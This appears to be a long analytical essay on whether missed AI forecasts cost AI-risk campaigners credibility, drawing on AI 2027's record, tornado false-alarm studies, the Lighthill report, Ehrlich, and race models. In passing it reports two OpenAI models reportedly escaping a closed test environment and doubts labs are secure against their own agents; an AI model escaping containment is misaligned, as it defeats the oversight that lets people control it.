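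David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, said that weekend that "The Doomer narratives were wrong." *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate* (Lichtenberg, 2025) lists his four reasons. The leading models were performing at similar levels instead of one racing ahead, and cheaper open models were spreading power more widely. He also expected many specialised applications to share the gains, and thought AI still needed people to direct and check it. The text printed in Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* adds the caveat that the race was dynamic and "this could change". Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House policy adviser, went further and called the idea of imminent AGI harmful and "effectively proven wrong".

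No well-known forecast had missed. The year in the title of AI 2027 was still more than 16 months away, and Kokotajlo's median that month was the end of 2029. GPT-5 was also in line with the trend that METR had been measuring, according to *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences* in Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy. Transformer blamed much of the trouble on the name. OpenAI had taught people to expect a big jump from each new number, then gave the name GPT-5 to a refinement. If it had used that name for an earlier model, o3, the same technical progress might not have produced the same headlines. So people who warn about AI can lose credibility because of a company's marketing, which they don't control.

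The press did not all reach the same verdict either. On 21 August, Wong (2025) called the industry's apocalyptic voices "harder to dismiss" in *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier*.

There is no good evidence that any policy changed as a result. The Trump administration had favoured rapid development with few rules since January 2025, when, according to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*, Trump signed an order removing regulatory and financial barriers. The push to stop states from regulating AI also began before GPT-5 was released. Transformer's *The worst (and funniest) AI takes of 2025* records that the Senate struck a ban on state regulation from a bill on 1 July, more than a month before the release. When Trump tried to achieve the same end by executive order in December, he was reviving an aim he had held before the episode.

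Trump also agreed in August to let Nvidia and AMD export AI chips to China in return for 15% of the sales. Transformer covered the deal in the same issue as GPT-5 without connecting the two. But SB 53, which a trade association was still urging California's governor to oppose in mid-August, later became the first major American AI safety law.

The effects on persuasion are harder to see. Transformer predicted that preparing for transformative AI would come to seem less urgent. Later that year, Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* drew on recent interviews with 20 people who study or advocate AI safety. Some were relieved to have more time, and most said that their own timelines had lengthened slightly. Several were frustrated with policymakers. Kokotajlo said that AI policy "seems to be getting worse", and the interviewees worried that Washington would overreact to one disappointing product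 and put recent progress at risk. The interviewees have a stake in the matter, and nobody seems to have measured whether previously sympathetic officials changed their minds. Sacks and Krishnan worked for an administration that already opposed most regulation, so the episode mainly gave them an argument for a position they already held.

### The record of AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best test of how a forecast fares in public, because its authors kept records. When it appeared in April 2025, they thought 2027 was the most likely single year for the events it described, but they did not think AI was more likely than not to arrive by then. In November they added a note explaining that their medians had been "somewhat longer" even at publication.

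Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's authors, discussed its reception in episode 50 of AXRP (2026), a podcast about AI risk research. The scenario drew about as much attention as he would have predicted in a one-in-ten best case. Partly because of its name, readers focused on dates more than the team had expected. Lifland thought many readers moved in the right direction, towards believing that AI could come quickly, but some fixed on 2027 exactly or were annoyed to learn that it was not the authors' median forecast. The team had also worried about seeming too sure of the outcome, which was partly why it wrote two endings.

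The press then made the same mistake in reverse when the team published forecasts with later dates at the start of 2026. The Guardian ran the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* describes the errors in this coverage. The Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror implied that the team had been confident about 2027. Several newspapers compared the old most likely year with a new median, which made the change look bigger than it was. The team accepted part of the blame for this error because it had not displayed its old medians prominently. Some newspapers also attributed the default figures on the team's website to Kokotajlo when they were Lifland's.

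The record is less dramatic when it compares only each author's median date for AI that at least matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| When the forecast was made | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 (publication) | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

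In the nine months after publication, Kokotajlo's median moved later by about two and a half years, and Lifland's by about three and a half. Over a longer period, both had moved earlier by much more. Kokotajlo's 2018 estimate implied a median of around 2070, and Lifland's median in 2021 was 2060.

The team then shortened its forecasts again during 2026, and by November it expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 after all. That month Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported that experts thought superintelligent AI might come as soon as 2027. Someone who followed only the headlines would have seen 2027 announced, withdrawn and announced again in 20 months. The team revised its estimates as evidence came in, as forecasters should, but to such a reader the changes could easily look like guesswork.

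In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They found that the numerical measures of progress were moving at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. At that speed, the scenario's leap from fully automated coding to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. A note added in July raised the figure to about 75%. In August, Lifland and colleagues put it at 70% to 90%, depending on which measures they counted and how they combined them.

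The August review also listed misses. The scenario had China consolidating its AI projects in mid-2026, which does not seem to have happened. It also had the leading American company secure against insiders and criminal hackers by then, but the review doubted that Anthropic and OpenAI were secure even against their own AI agents. The scenario's largest numerical error was in how much AI was on the public's mind. The survey chosen to measure this showed no rise, though in the review's view AI plainly mattered more to people than a year earlier, and the survey might have been a poor measure.

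By November, AI was ahead of the scenario on one measure. Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's report that AI was already speeding up AI research as much as the scenario predicted it would five months later. The forecasters choose the measures and grade their own predictions, so an outside grader might score them differently. Even so, progress at 65% to 90% of the predicted pace is a much better record than "delayed" suggests.

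Before the November forecasts, Ord predicted that people who worry about AI risk would lose some standing in 2027, because a vast number of people had heard of the scenario and many outlets had reported it as a sharp prediction rather than an illustration. He also thought that if timelines turned out long, the whole community might lose much of its power because the public would see its ideas as discredited.

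The November forecast makes that prediction matter more for the team's credibility. The team gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive by the end of 2027. If it doesn't, a listener undecided between the team and a sceptic who gave 5% should lower their confidence in the team from 50% to between 27% and 41%. Much of this loss would be deserved, since the forecast is sincere and no longer just a story set in the most likely year.

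Defenders of the title have a reply similar to the one Ó hÉigeartaigh received in 2023. If AI has advanced so far by the end of 2027 that nobody thinks of it as an ordinary technology, people will forgive a scenario that was early by a year or two. If AI has stalled, a title with 2029 in it would have fared no better. This reply handles the two extremes well but is less convincing for the case in between, in which AI is everywhere, earns a great deal of money and has caused no catastrophe.

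### Warnings gain ground in 2026

Thirteen months after Sacks's post, warnings about AI were reaching more people than ever. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives" in a post that passed 100 million views within days. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares it with earlier resignations. Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about one million.

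Politicians responded within about two days. The Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and Bernie Sanders was working on legislation to pause AI development. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, backed Coxon and put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. The momentum lasted into the autumn. In October, Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #188* described congressional hearings, further shifts in public opinion and an AI safety accord that technology leaders had signed at the White House. By late November, according to his *AI #196*, senators were calling for action on AI.

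The "doomers" suffered a setback in August 2025, when GPT-5 disappointed. A year later, a senator from the president's own party took them seriously, which is good evidence that credibility can recover after such a setback.

People listened to warnings about AI again in the autumn of 2026, but this is only weak evidence that they would do so in a world where AI really is late. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* stresses how much AI had changed in a year, with large advances in autonomy, hacking ability and speeding up AI research. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had asked the American government to support tools for deliberately pacing development, after two OpenAI models reportedly escaped a closed test environment. If AI arrived late, few events like these would occur to restore the credibility of people who had warned too early. The worry is that the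 public would stop listening in the years before it arrived.

Lichtenberg's main explanation is that an audience already angry with the industry was readier to believe its critics. Public opinion turned against data centres in February and March 2026. By September, 64% of Americans in a Reuters/Ipsos survey did not think building them rapidly was good, and 77% worried about higher electricity bills. This explanation has more bearing on late arrival, because people could resent power bills and data centres just as much if transformative AI were 20 years away. Campaigners in that world might also find willing listeners. But Hinton's warning had far less political effect in May 2023, when the public was mostly astonished by AI and there was no backlash to build on. That is some evidence against the hope that impressive AI alone will keep people concerned.

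He also offers an explanation he calls less comfortable, the "availability cascade." The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein use this term for a process in which a claim comes to seem more plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so Coxon's huge audience does not make him more credible than Sharma. If part of the shift came about this way, that part may not last through several uneventful years.

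The shift also means that more credibility could be lost. In 2023, Ó hÉigeartaigh worried, among other things, about politicians who had staked their reputations on the issue, and there are more of them now. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% within a decade could be reasonable and still be followed by ten quiet years. If the probability were 15%, for example, that would happen 85% of the time. People outside the laboratories increasingly hear such numbers as a safety alarm, as Axios points out, and in 2036 they may not remember that the forecast was a probability.

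### How to lose less

Ó hÉigeartaigh's first remedy was for campaigners to say plainly that nobody knows when dangerous AI will arrive and that it may well take more than a decade. They should then explain why the subject is still urgent: AI might come sooner, choices made now have lasting effects, and the problems need far more time than they have had. Ord adds that campaigners should be less willing to make claims that would discredit their position if AI came late.

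AI 2027 stated its uncertainty several times in the text, but people still credited it with a firm date. Caveats have to be in the part that people repeat, such as the title or the headline number. Kokotajlo now thinks that, of his three favourite titles, only "What Superintelligence Looks Like", which has no year in it, would have been better. A campaigner could also set a date in advance for taking stock, as *Consider chilling out in 2028* suggests.

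Caution has drawbacks too. A vaguer title would probably have reached fewer people, and some who defend the authors argue that anyone who sincerely expects AI soon should say so loudly, so that listeners can treat the problem with proper urgency and hold the speaker to account if nothing happens. The public can't tell good forecasters from bad ones if their forecasts are too hedged to be proven wrong.

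A campaigner can avoid part of this dilemma by making an argument that doesn't depend on a specific date. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who has long warned about uncontrolled AI, told Obsolete that the case "isn't about imminence". Toner said that if AGI were possible at any time in the next 30 years, a lot of people should be working on it. This kind of argument still holds if 2027 passes without AGI. It is less useful to someone who wants emergency measures this year, because the case for those measures depends on time being short.

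Ó hÉigeartaigh also recommended alliances with researchers who study AI's present harms, such as bias, misinformation and the power of large technology companies. If AI came late, he thought, these researchers would probably seem to have been right. Many of their proposals, such as outside evaluation of AI systems, licensing, legal liability and international oversight, would also help against later dangers. Campaigners who had worked with them would still have credible partners after their own forecasts failed.

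Such alliances are difficult to build. Many people concerned with present harms think claims of rapid progress are exaggerated, and some regard AGI as a distraction or a scam, so they dispute the claim on which the campaigners' credibility depends. Groups that share an opponent may also have different aims. According to figures that Lichtenberg cites, local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 data-centre projects worth roughly $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026. This opposition is a considerable political force, but people who object to a data centre's electricity use have no particular reason to care whether the models inside it are safe.

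## Do people stop listening after false alarms?

Nobody has measured how a missed AI forecast affects people's response to later warnings. The closest research is on weather warnings, where psychologists call the loss of response after false alarms the "cry wolf" effect. Tornado warnings in the United States are a good test because about three-quarters are false alarms, meaning that no tornado touches down in the warned area while the warning lasts. If false alarms alone made people stop listening, few Americans would still take shelter when warned.

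### Tornado warnings

The strongest evidence that people stop listening after false alarms comes from tornado casualties. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in places with different false-alarm ratios, the share of warnings that prove false. Other things being equal, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and expected injuries 14% to 32% higher where the ratio was one standard deviation higher. Longer warning times prevented about as many casualties as false alarms added, so forecasters could not reduce casualties by issuing more warnings and accepting more false ones, or by issuing fewer to avoid false ones. The study did not observe whether people took shelter, so the idea that false alarms led them to ignore warnings is an inference.

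For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) telephoned households within weeks of 17 weather events between 2008 and 2010. They completed 804 interviews, with a response rate of 11%. People in counties with a higher false-alarm ratio, the share of warnings that turn out to be false, were less likely to have done anything to protect themselves. The estimate implies that a ratio ten percentage points higher lowers the odds of acting by about 18%. Having no family emergency plan lowered the odds by more than half, about as much as a ratio almost 40 points higher.

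Four years later, *Cry Wolf Effect?*, by Lim, Liu and Egnoto, found no such pattern. They ran four online surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern states and matched each person to their county's false alarm record over five years. The actual false alarm ratio did not predict whether people said they had acted on a warning. In the first pair of surveys, a ratio ten points higher was associated with about 6% higher odds of acting. The margin of error runs from about 3% lower to 15% higher, which rules out an 18% drop.

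Sample size alone does not explain the gap, but other differences between the studies might. Trainor's 804 interviews came from only 17 places, so anything else that set those places apart, such as local habits or housing, could have produced the pattern. Lim's respondents were recalling a tornado that might have happened years earlier, and they may have misremembered what they did. Trainor's team urged caution about its own result, and earlier studies of hurricanes, floods and tornadoes had mostly found no effect.

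The two teams do agree that people have little idea how often warnings fail. Lim's respondents guessed, on average, that 39% of warnings were false alarms. The true average for their counties was about 87%, and their guesses were unrelated to the local rate. Almost two-thirds of Trainor's respondents rated the frequency of false alarms at one or two on a ten-point scale, although more than half of warnings were false in most of their areas. The weather service does not announce that a warning was false, so residents have to judge for themselves, and they disagree about what counts as a false alarm. In Trainor's survey, 41% described it as a reasonable warning that happened not to come true, while 35% described it as a warning that nobody should have given.

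Actual and perceived false alarm ratios give different results because they measure different things. The actual ratio is calculated for a place, and people there could respond to a run of false alarms without being able to say how many there were. The perceived ratio depends partly on what people think of the forecaster. Trainor's respondents who trusted their local weather providers more thought false alarms were rarer. The perceived ratio did not predict behaviour in Trainor's data, while in Lim's, people who thought false alarms were common were slightly *more* likely to report taking shelter or collecting supplies. Perhaps attentive people both notice false alarms and act on warnings, or perhaps people remember a false alarm better if they took shelter for it. A survey taken at one time can't be used to tell which explanation is right.

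### What an experiment adds

An experiment can vary the number of false alarms while holding everything else fixed. *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) had students play a road-maintenance manager. Each night they could pay $1,000 to salt the roads or risk a $5,000 penalty if the temperature fell below freezing, so salting cost less on average whenever the chance of freezing was above 20%. The researchers varied the false alarms by changing the chance of freezing at which a computer aid recommended salting. LeClerc's doctoral thesis, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014), gives the full results for 354 students over 60 nights, 18 of them freezing.

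| Aid advises salt at a frost chance of | Nights advised | False alarms | Freezing nights missed | Trust (1 to 6) | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 68% | 0 | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 45 | 64% | 2 | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 30 | 60% | 6 | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 15 | 53% | 11 | 2.76 | 1.00 |

A compliance score of 1 means that students did what the aid advised no more often than students who never saw the advice. Insurance Journal's *How 'Crying Wolf' in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) reports that raising the false alarm rate from 64% to 68% reduced both compliance and the quality of decisions, an effect the researchers called moderate. Lowering the rate from 64% to 60% made no significant difference. This explains why the researchers could claim evidence of a cry-wolf effect while Lim's team cited the same experiment as evidence against one. At the bottom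 of the table, the aid missed 11 of the 18 freezing nights, and students stopped following it even though they said they trusted it most.

Telling students the probability of frost alongside the advice helped more than reducing false alarms. At the 20% threshold, it raised compliance from 1.11 to 1.20 and closed nearly half the gap between the students' decisions and the best possible ones. People who get a probability with a warning know from the start that the event may not happen. But in an earlier experiment in LeClerc's thesis, when large forecast errors came first and small ones later, the students' trust did not recover.

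### Machine intelligence and the Lighthill report

The history of AI is a better guide to how governments decide whether to fund a science than students' decisions about salting imaginary roads. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two American pioneers of the field, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. The chess prediction came true only in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, and Simon's 1965 prediction had plainly failed by 1985.

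In 1973 Britain's Science Research Council published a review of AI by the mathematician James Lighthill. He saw value in automating particular tasks and in using computers to study the brain, but thought the work meant to join the two, such as building general-purpose robots, had produced little of what its advocates had promised. Methods that worked on toy problems failed on larger ones because the number of possibilities to search grew too fast. British funding for general AI research then shrank, and only a few universities kept sizeable groups.

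The forecasters lost very little. Newell and Simon shared the Turing Award in 1975, and Simon won the Nobel prize in economics three years later. The field suffered instead, and researchers in Edinburgh lost support even though Americans had made the boldest dated promises. The statistician I. J. Good had written in 1965 about machines that could design better machines, but no movement had formed around the idea, so there was little for the failed forecasts to discredit beyond the field itself.

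Missed dates only partly explain the cuts. The historian Jon Agar has argued that Lighthill believed throughout his career that good research should stay close to practical problems, and that the council steered the review before he wrote it. In the United States, Congress had been pressing the Defense Department since 1969 to fund work with direct military uses, which hurt open-ended AI research too. The missed promises gave critics a good argument, but some of them already wanted to spend the money differently.

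British funding for AI returned in 1983 with the Alvey programme, largely because Japan had announced an ambitious computing project, and not because the forecasts of 1958 had proved right. A second slump followed in the late 1980s, when the market for specialised AI computers collapsed and programs that encoded experts' knowledge proved costly to maintain. For years after, some researchers avoided the term "artificial intelligence" and described their work as machine learning or informatics.

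### Famine and finite resources

The biologist Paul Ehrlich is a closer match for AI risk than the early AI researchers, because he warned of a disaster while they had promised something good. *The Population Bomb*, his 1968 bestseller, opened by declaring that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s whatever anyone did. Famines did kill people that decade, in Bangladesh, Ethiopia and elsewhere, but far fewer than he predicted. World population has since more than doubled, and food production has grown faster.

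*The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 report on finite resources, was more careful. It used a computer model to argue that growth would end within a hundred years if nothing changed, and it presented several scenarios. But a table in the book estimated that known oil reserves would last about 20 years if consumption kept growing. Critics later quoted figures like this one as failed predictions, although the same table gave oil about 50 years if reserves were five times larger.

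Ehrlich lost a famous bet with the economist Julian Simon. In 1980 he bet that five metals would rise in price over the next ten years, after adjusting for inflation. All five became cheaper, and he sent Simon a cheque for $576.07, though he would have won over many other ten-year periods. His reputation suffered with economists and many journalists, but his own profession kept honouring him. In 1990, the year he paid, he received a MacArthur fellowship and shared the Crafoord Prize, a leading award in ecology.

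His field also avoided a winter. Environmental science expanded through the 1970s as governments set up agencies to deal with pollution. Economists attacked the modelling behind *The Limits to Growth*, but they were disputing its method, and they began before any of the predicted dates had arrived.

The campaign to limit population growth fared worse, only partly because people stopped believing the forecasts. During India's state of emergency, from 1975 to 1977, officials sterilised millions of people, many under pressure or by force. Voters removed the government in 1977, and the backlash set back voluntary family planning. A widespread belief that time had run out made the coercion easier to defend, though Ehrlich did not cause it, since India's programme was older than his book. In 1984 the Reagan administration declared population growth in itself a neutral phenomenon, a position shaped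 partly by the failed forecasts and partly by opposition to abortion. The forecasts still hurt efforts to pass climate policy, because opponents cite them as proof that environmentalists always exaggerate.

Ehrlich's defenders reply that his warnings helped prevent what he predicted, by encouraging family planning and crop research. That may be partly true, though the new wheat varieties that greatly increased harvests in India and Pakistan were already spreading when the book came out. If warnings about AI lead companies to take precautions and nothing terrible happens, the public could likewise conclude that the forecast was wrong.

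### How much of this applies to AI?

The weather studies probably understate the danger for AI forecasters. A county in Lim's surveys had about a dozen tornado warnings in five years, and each turned out to be right or wrong within hours. People can get used to that, and they know from the news that tornadoes are real even if every recent local warning was false. Transformative AI can arrive only once, if it ever does, and until then every predicted date that passes is a false alarm. Meanwhile, the public has only the forecasters' judgement as a reason to believe it is possible.

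Responding to a warning about AI also takes far more time and resources. A family that shelters for nothing loses part of an evening, and Lim's respondents mostly felt relief afterwards. A minister who spent two years on an emergency law for AI that did not come would have more reason to resent the advice, and funders in 1973 were in a position more like the minister's.

Visible progress helps preserve trust, at least in the field itself. By 1973 AI had little to show the public, and a funding collapse like Britain's is hard to imagine while companies earn billions from the technology. Progress does less for people who warned of danger, as Ó hÉigeartaigh's critics and defenders were already arguing in 2023. Their position would still differ from Ehrlich's, because rising harvests were evidence against the famine he predicted, while better AI is not evidence that more powerful AI would be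 safe, even if the public takes it that way.

The historical cases are also biased, because people remember the missed forecasts that damaged a field and rarely write about the harmless ones. Two famous failures can show how the damage spreads but not how often it happens, and in both, other causes contributed to it. A reasonable guess is that AI warnings would get moderately less attention for some years after a missed date, with a small chance of something much worse if governments had taken drastic steps because of the forecast.

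The harm from lost trust also depends on when AI arrives. British AI funding recovered about ten years after the Lighthill report, and only because a foreign rival alarmed the government. If a missed date in 2028 caused a similar loss of trust, trust might recover by 2040, and the loss might do little harm if AI came in 2045. The loss would do the most harm if AI came in the early 2030s, while officials still remembered the false alarm.

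## Does talk of imminent AI speed up the race?

A warning that AI is near can also do harm if people believe it. Investors, engineers and ministers who expect transformative AI within a few years might try to make it safer, or they might try to get it first. Critics of urgent campaigning fear that too many will try to get it first, which would make AI arrive sooner and its developers take less care.

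The harm from talk of imminent AI is hard to trace, because the competitors had other reasons to race. AI companies would want to beat one another even if nobody had mentioned extinction, and the US government would worry about Chinese technology anyway. To blame urgent talk for a race, a critic has to show that it led someone to do something they would not otherwise have done.

### Investors

In an online discussion among people who work on AI risk, one reader wondered why anyone worried about safety would try to convince the public that AI is near. An investor who believed this but didn't think AI was dangerous would rush to invest in it, which would make it arrive sooner and make it more dangerous.

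A researcher who had published such a paper replied that they had worried beforehand about speeding up the race, but that this did not seem to have happened. In their experience, almost everyone who sincerely believed in short timelines was scared. When investors said that timelines were short, they usually meant that AI companies' revenue would grow a hundredfold in five years, not that those companies could soon impose a worldwide dictatorship. Venture capitalists who believed in the revenue growth mostly backed start-ups that build products on other companies' models, because few venture firms can afford to buy into the leading laboratories. The researcher also noticed no jump in Nvidia's share price when the paper came out.

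The share price is a weak test, because a single paper would move it only by telling traders something they did not know. The researcher admitted that it was hard to judge and that the people who got in touch were probably not typical. Funding product start-ups can also do harm, because they pay the leading laboratories to use their models, and that revenue helps to fund the next model. The researcher agreed that this could plausibly shorten timelines, but thought it quite different from investing in the laboratories directly.

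The clearest example of a forecast leading to investment comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In June 2024 he published *Situational Awareness*, a widely read essay that called for a trillion-dollar build-out of computing power and energy so that America could beat China to superintelligence. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that he launched a hedge fund of the same name shortly afterwards. It puts the fund's reported size at over $1.5 billion, mostly invested in energy companies, chips and data centres.

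Aschenbrenner's public argument that AI was near attracted investors to his fund, but the sum is small compared with total investment in AI. In testimony to Congress, Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, cited an estimate that big technology companies would invest about $650 billion in AI in 2026. The fund's holdings are worth less than 0.25% of that. Buying shares from other investors also gives the companies no new cash, though higher share prices make it easier for them to raise some. Aschenbrenner may have had a larger effect on the executives who decide how to spend the $650 billion, but that is conjecture.

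### Founders

Some defenders of the short-timelines wager say that work aimed at early arrival rarely does much damage if AI comes late. A commenter on Ord's essay doubted this and cited Anthropic as an example. The commenter said that Anthropic and companies like it reason that AI could be coming soon, so careful people should get to the forefront and do their best to make it safe, and that these companies then push the forefront forward.

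Another participant thought this reasoning made no difference. In their view, AI companies exist to build powerful AI, cannot choose to slow down because of how they are structured, and would behave the same way without a respectable justification. Someone replied that this is not entirely true, and that the justification also matters to outsiders who fund or support the companies for the sake of safety.

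Part of this is documented. Transformer recounts that researchers alarmed by OpenAI's pace left to found Anthropic, and that Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes, once gave OpenAI a $30 million grant. (The foundation, since renamed Coefficient Giving, is also Transformer's main funder.) In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei described a strategy in which allied democracies would scale up AI quickly while denying their rivals the best chips. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), both he and Altman say that a more democratic world depends on democracies reaching AGI before authoritarian states.

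It is much less clear what would have happened without Anthropic. Its staff and investors might have gone to OpenAI or Google and advanced AI there. Being at the frontier also gave Amodei evidence about the cyber abilities of Anthropic's own model, which he used to argue for compulsory testing. But METR estimated that progress at Anthropic was running at about twice its historical rate, which makes it hard to describe the company as merely keeping up with its competitors.

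The weak step in the founders' reasoning is the claim that AI is coming anyway. A careful founder loses nothing by joining in if the date is fixed. But if several founders assume it is fixed and join, together they may bring it forward, even though none of them would have alone.

### What another competitor does to safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much care developers take when they race to build AI. Each of *n* teams has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety builds AI first. Its AI works with probability *s*, and otherwise there is a disaster.

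A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity and ranges from 0, when the team does not mind who wins, to 1, when a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning in place of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it, so the cut gains ε × *s* × *e* / µ. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely in the one case in *n* where the team would have won anyway, which costs ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

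s = µ / (e × n)

If this comes to more than 1, every team chooses complete safety. Otherwise, more teams and more enmity both mean less safety. A higher µ means more, because skill then counts for more and cutting corners for less. Armstrong and colleagues also solved the case in which every team knows every capability. The leader's safety then depends on its margin over the second-best team, so a close race is a dangerous one. These are the results with µ set to 1:

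| Teams | Enmity | Chance of disaster, nobody's capability known | Chance of disaster, everybody's capability known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

The model weakens the founders' argument. If a third team joins two others at full enmity, the safety level falls from a half to a third. It returns to a half only if the newcomer also lowers enmity among all the teams to two-thirds. The newcomer's good intentions don't help, because every team in the model has the same preferences. A truly careful team might refuse to cut corners at all, but it would seldom win. If it insisted on complete safety while its two rivals stayed at a third, it would come first in about one race in 81.

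Talk of imminent AI might raise *n* by tempting more teams to enter, and telling people that a rival's victory would be a catastrophe raises *e*. But although the model's teams compete to build AI first, the model doesn't determine when that happens. It therefore better supports the fear that such talk makes teams careless than the fear that it makes AI arrive sooner.

Some newer models do let firms choose their speed. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a few of them. In one, by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, splitting an industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed. In another, by Fudenberg and Koh, two firms share the risk of a disaster. The firms can go on racing for ever if the risk is low but not if it is high, and they find it harder to keep to a slower pace when they can hide their capabilities from each other.

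That last result looks like the opposite of Armstrong's, in which ignorance makes everyone safer, probably because the two describe different situations. A team that makes a single choice is calmer if it cannot see a rival close behind, but firms trying to go slowly together need to see that the others are also going slowly.

There is also a little experimental evidence. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had people play a simplified race in which they could develop an imaginary technology safely or unsafely. Players responded to their opponent's last move, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. Their general attitude to risk alone did not explain this. If executives and officials behave similarly, telling them that they are losing is riskier than telling them that AI is near. But the game left out regulators,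 lawsuits and the fear of a real disaster.

### Governments

American fear of losing an AI race to China is older than Washington's interest in imminent AGI. The warnings and military spending that accompanied it did not require a belief in AGI. Transformer dates the fear to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. The next year, Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting American work on technologies like facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. The Pentagon's annual request for AI money rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, while defence contractors warned about China and won large contracts.

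In 2017, OpenAI's Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up, according to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch".

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, three beliefs caught on in the Biden administration: that AGI would arrive soon, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever had it first would dominate permanently. Anyone who holds all three will think that coming first matters more than almost anything else. In January 2025, Axios reporters wrote that all their background conversations with Biden's senior officials had returned to the subject of China.

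Some of the people and money behind these ideas came from the field of catastrophic-risk research. Jason Matheny, one of several officials WIRED linked to the first chip controls, had studied existential risk at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which also published Armstrong's race model. Open Philanthropy funded RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, two research organisations that appear to have shaped the administration's thinking. It also funded a fellowship that placed AI specialists in Congress and federal agencies.

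This is the best-documented route from worry about imminent AI to a policy of racing, but the evidence is mostly journalists' accounts of private conversations and of who knew whom. Officials also have many ordinary reasons to worry about China.

Aschenbrenner's influence on governments is harder to establish. He predicted that China's leaders would come to see how much AGI mattered, and he thought the survival of the free world depended on the outcome. *Against racing to AGI* describes his essay only as reportedly influential in American policy circles. Later in 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. It is unclear whether the commission got the idea from him.

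The Trump administration offers a rough test of whether race talk depends on forecasts of imminent AGI. Krishnan, one of its AI advisers, called the idea of imminent AGI effectively disproven after GPT-5 disappointed in August 2025. Yet the administration's AI Action Plan has "Winning the Race" in its title, and its first line describes the United States as racing for global dominance in AI. Sacks defined victory as a world that runs on American technology. Officials can therefore talk of a race without expecting AGI soon. The forecasts seem to have changed what officials thought the race was for, and so whether they should keep chips from China to win a race to AGI or sell them there to gain market share.

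People in industry who wanted fewer rules would have brought up the race with China whether or not anyone had published a forecast for 2027. In 2024, opponents of SB 1047, the Californian AI safety bill, warned on a website paid for by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz that the bill would let China take the lead.

### Rhetoric that creates its own rival

China may not be racing to build AGI. Its main AI plan, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence and concentrates on spreading AI through industry. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 commits the country only to exploring ways to develop general AI. Transformer also notes that the government has not tried to centralise computing power, which a serious state-led effort would require. Chan told Congress that some Chinese companies talk about AGI, but that policymakers and the industry as a whole are running several different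 races and focus more on things like efficient models.

In an essay for The Wire China, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke argue that the race to AGI is really between American companies, which raise fears of Chinese AGI to fend off regulation. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a stronger claim, that the story of an American-Chinese race "began as, and in significant regards remains to date, a fiction". In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write more cautiously that China does not *yet* appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

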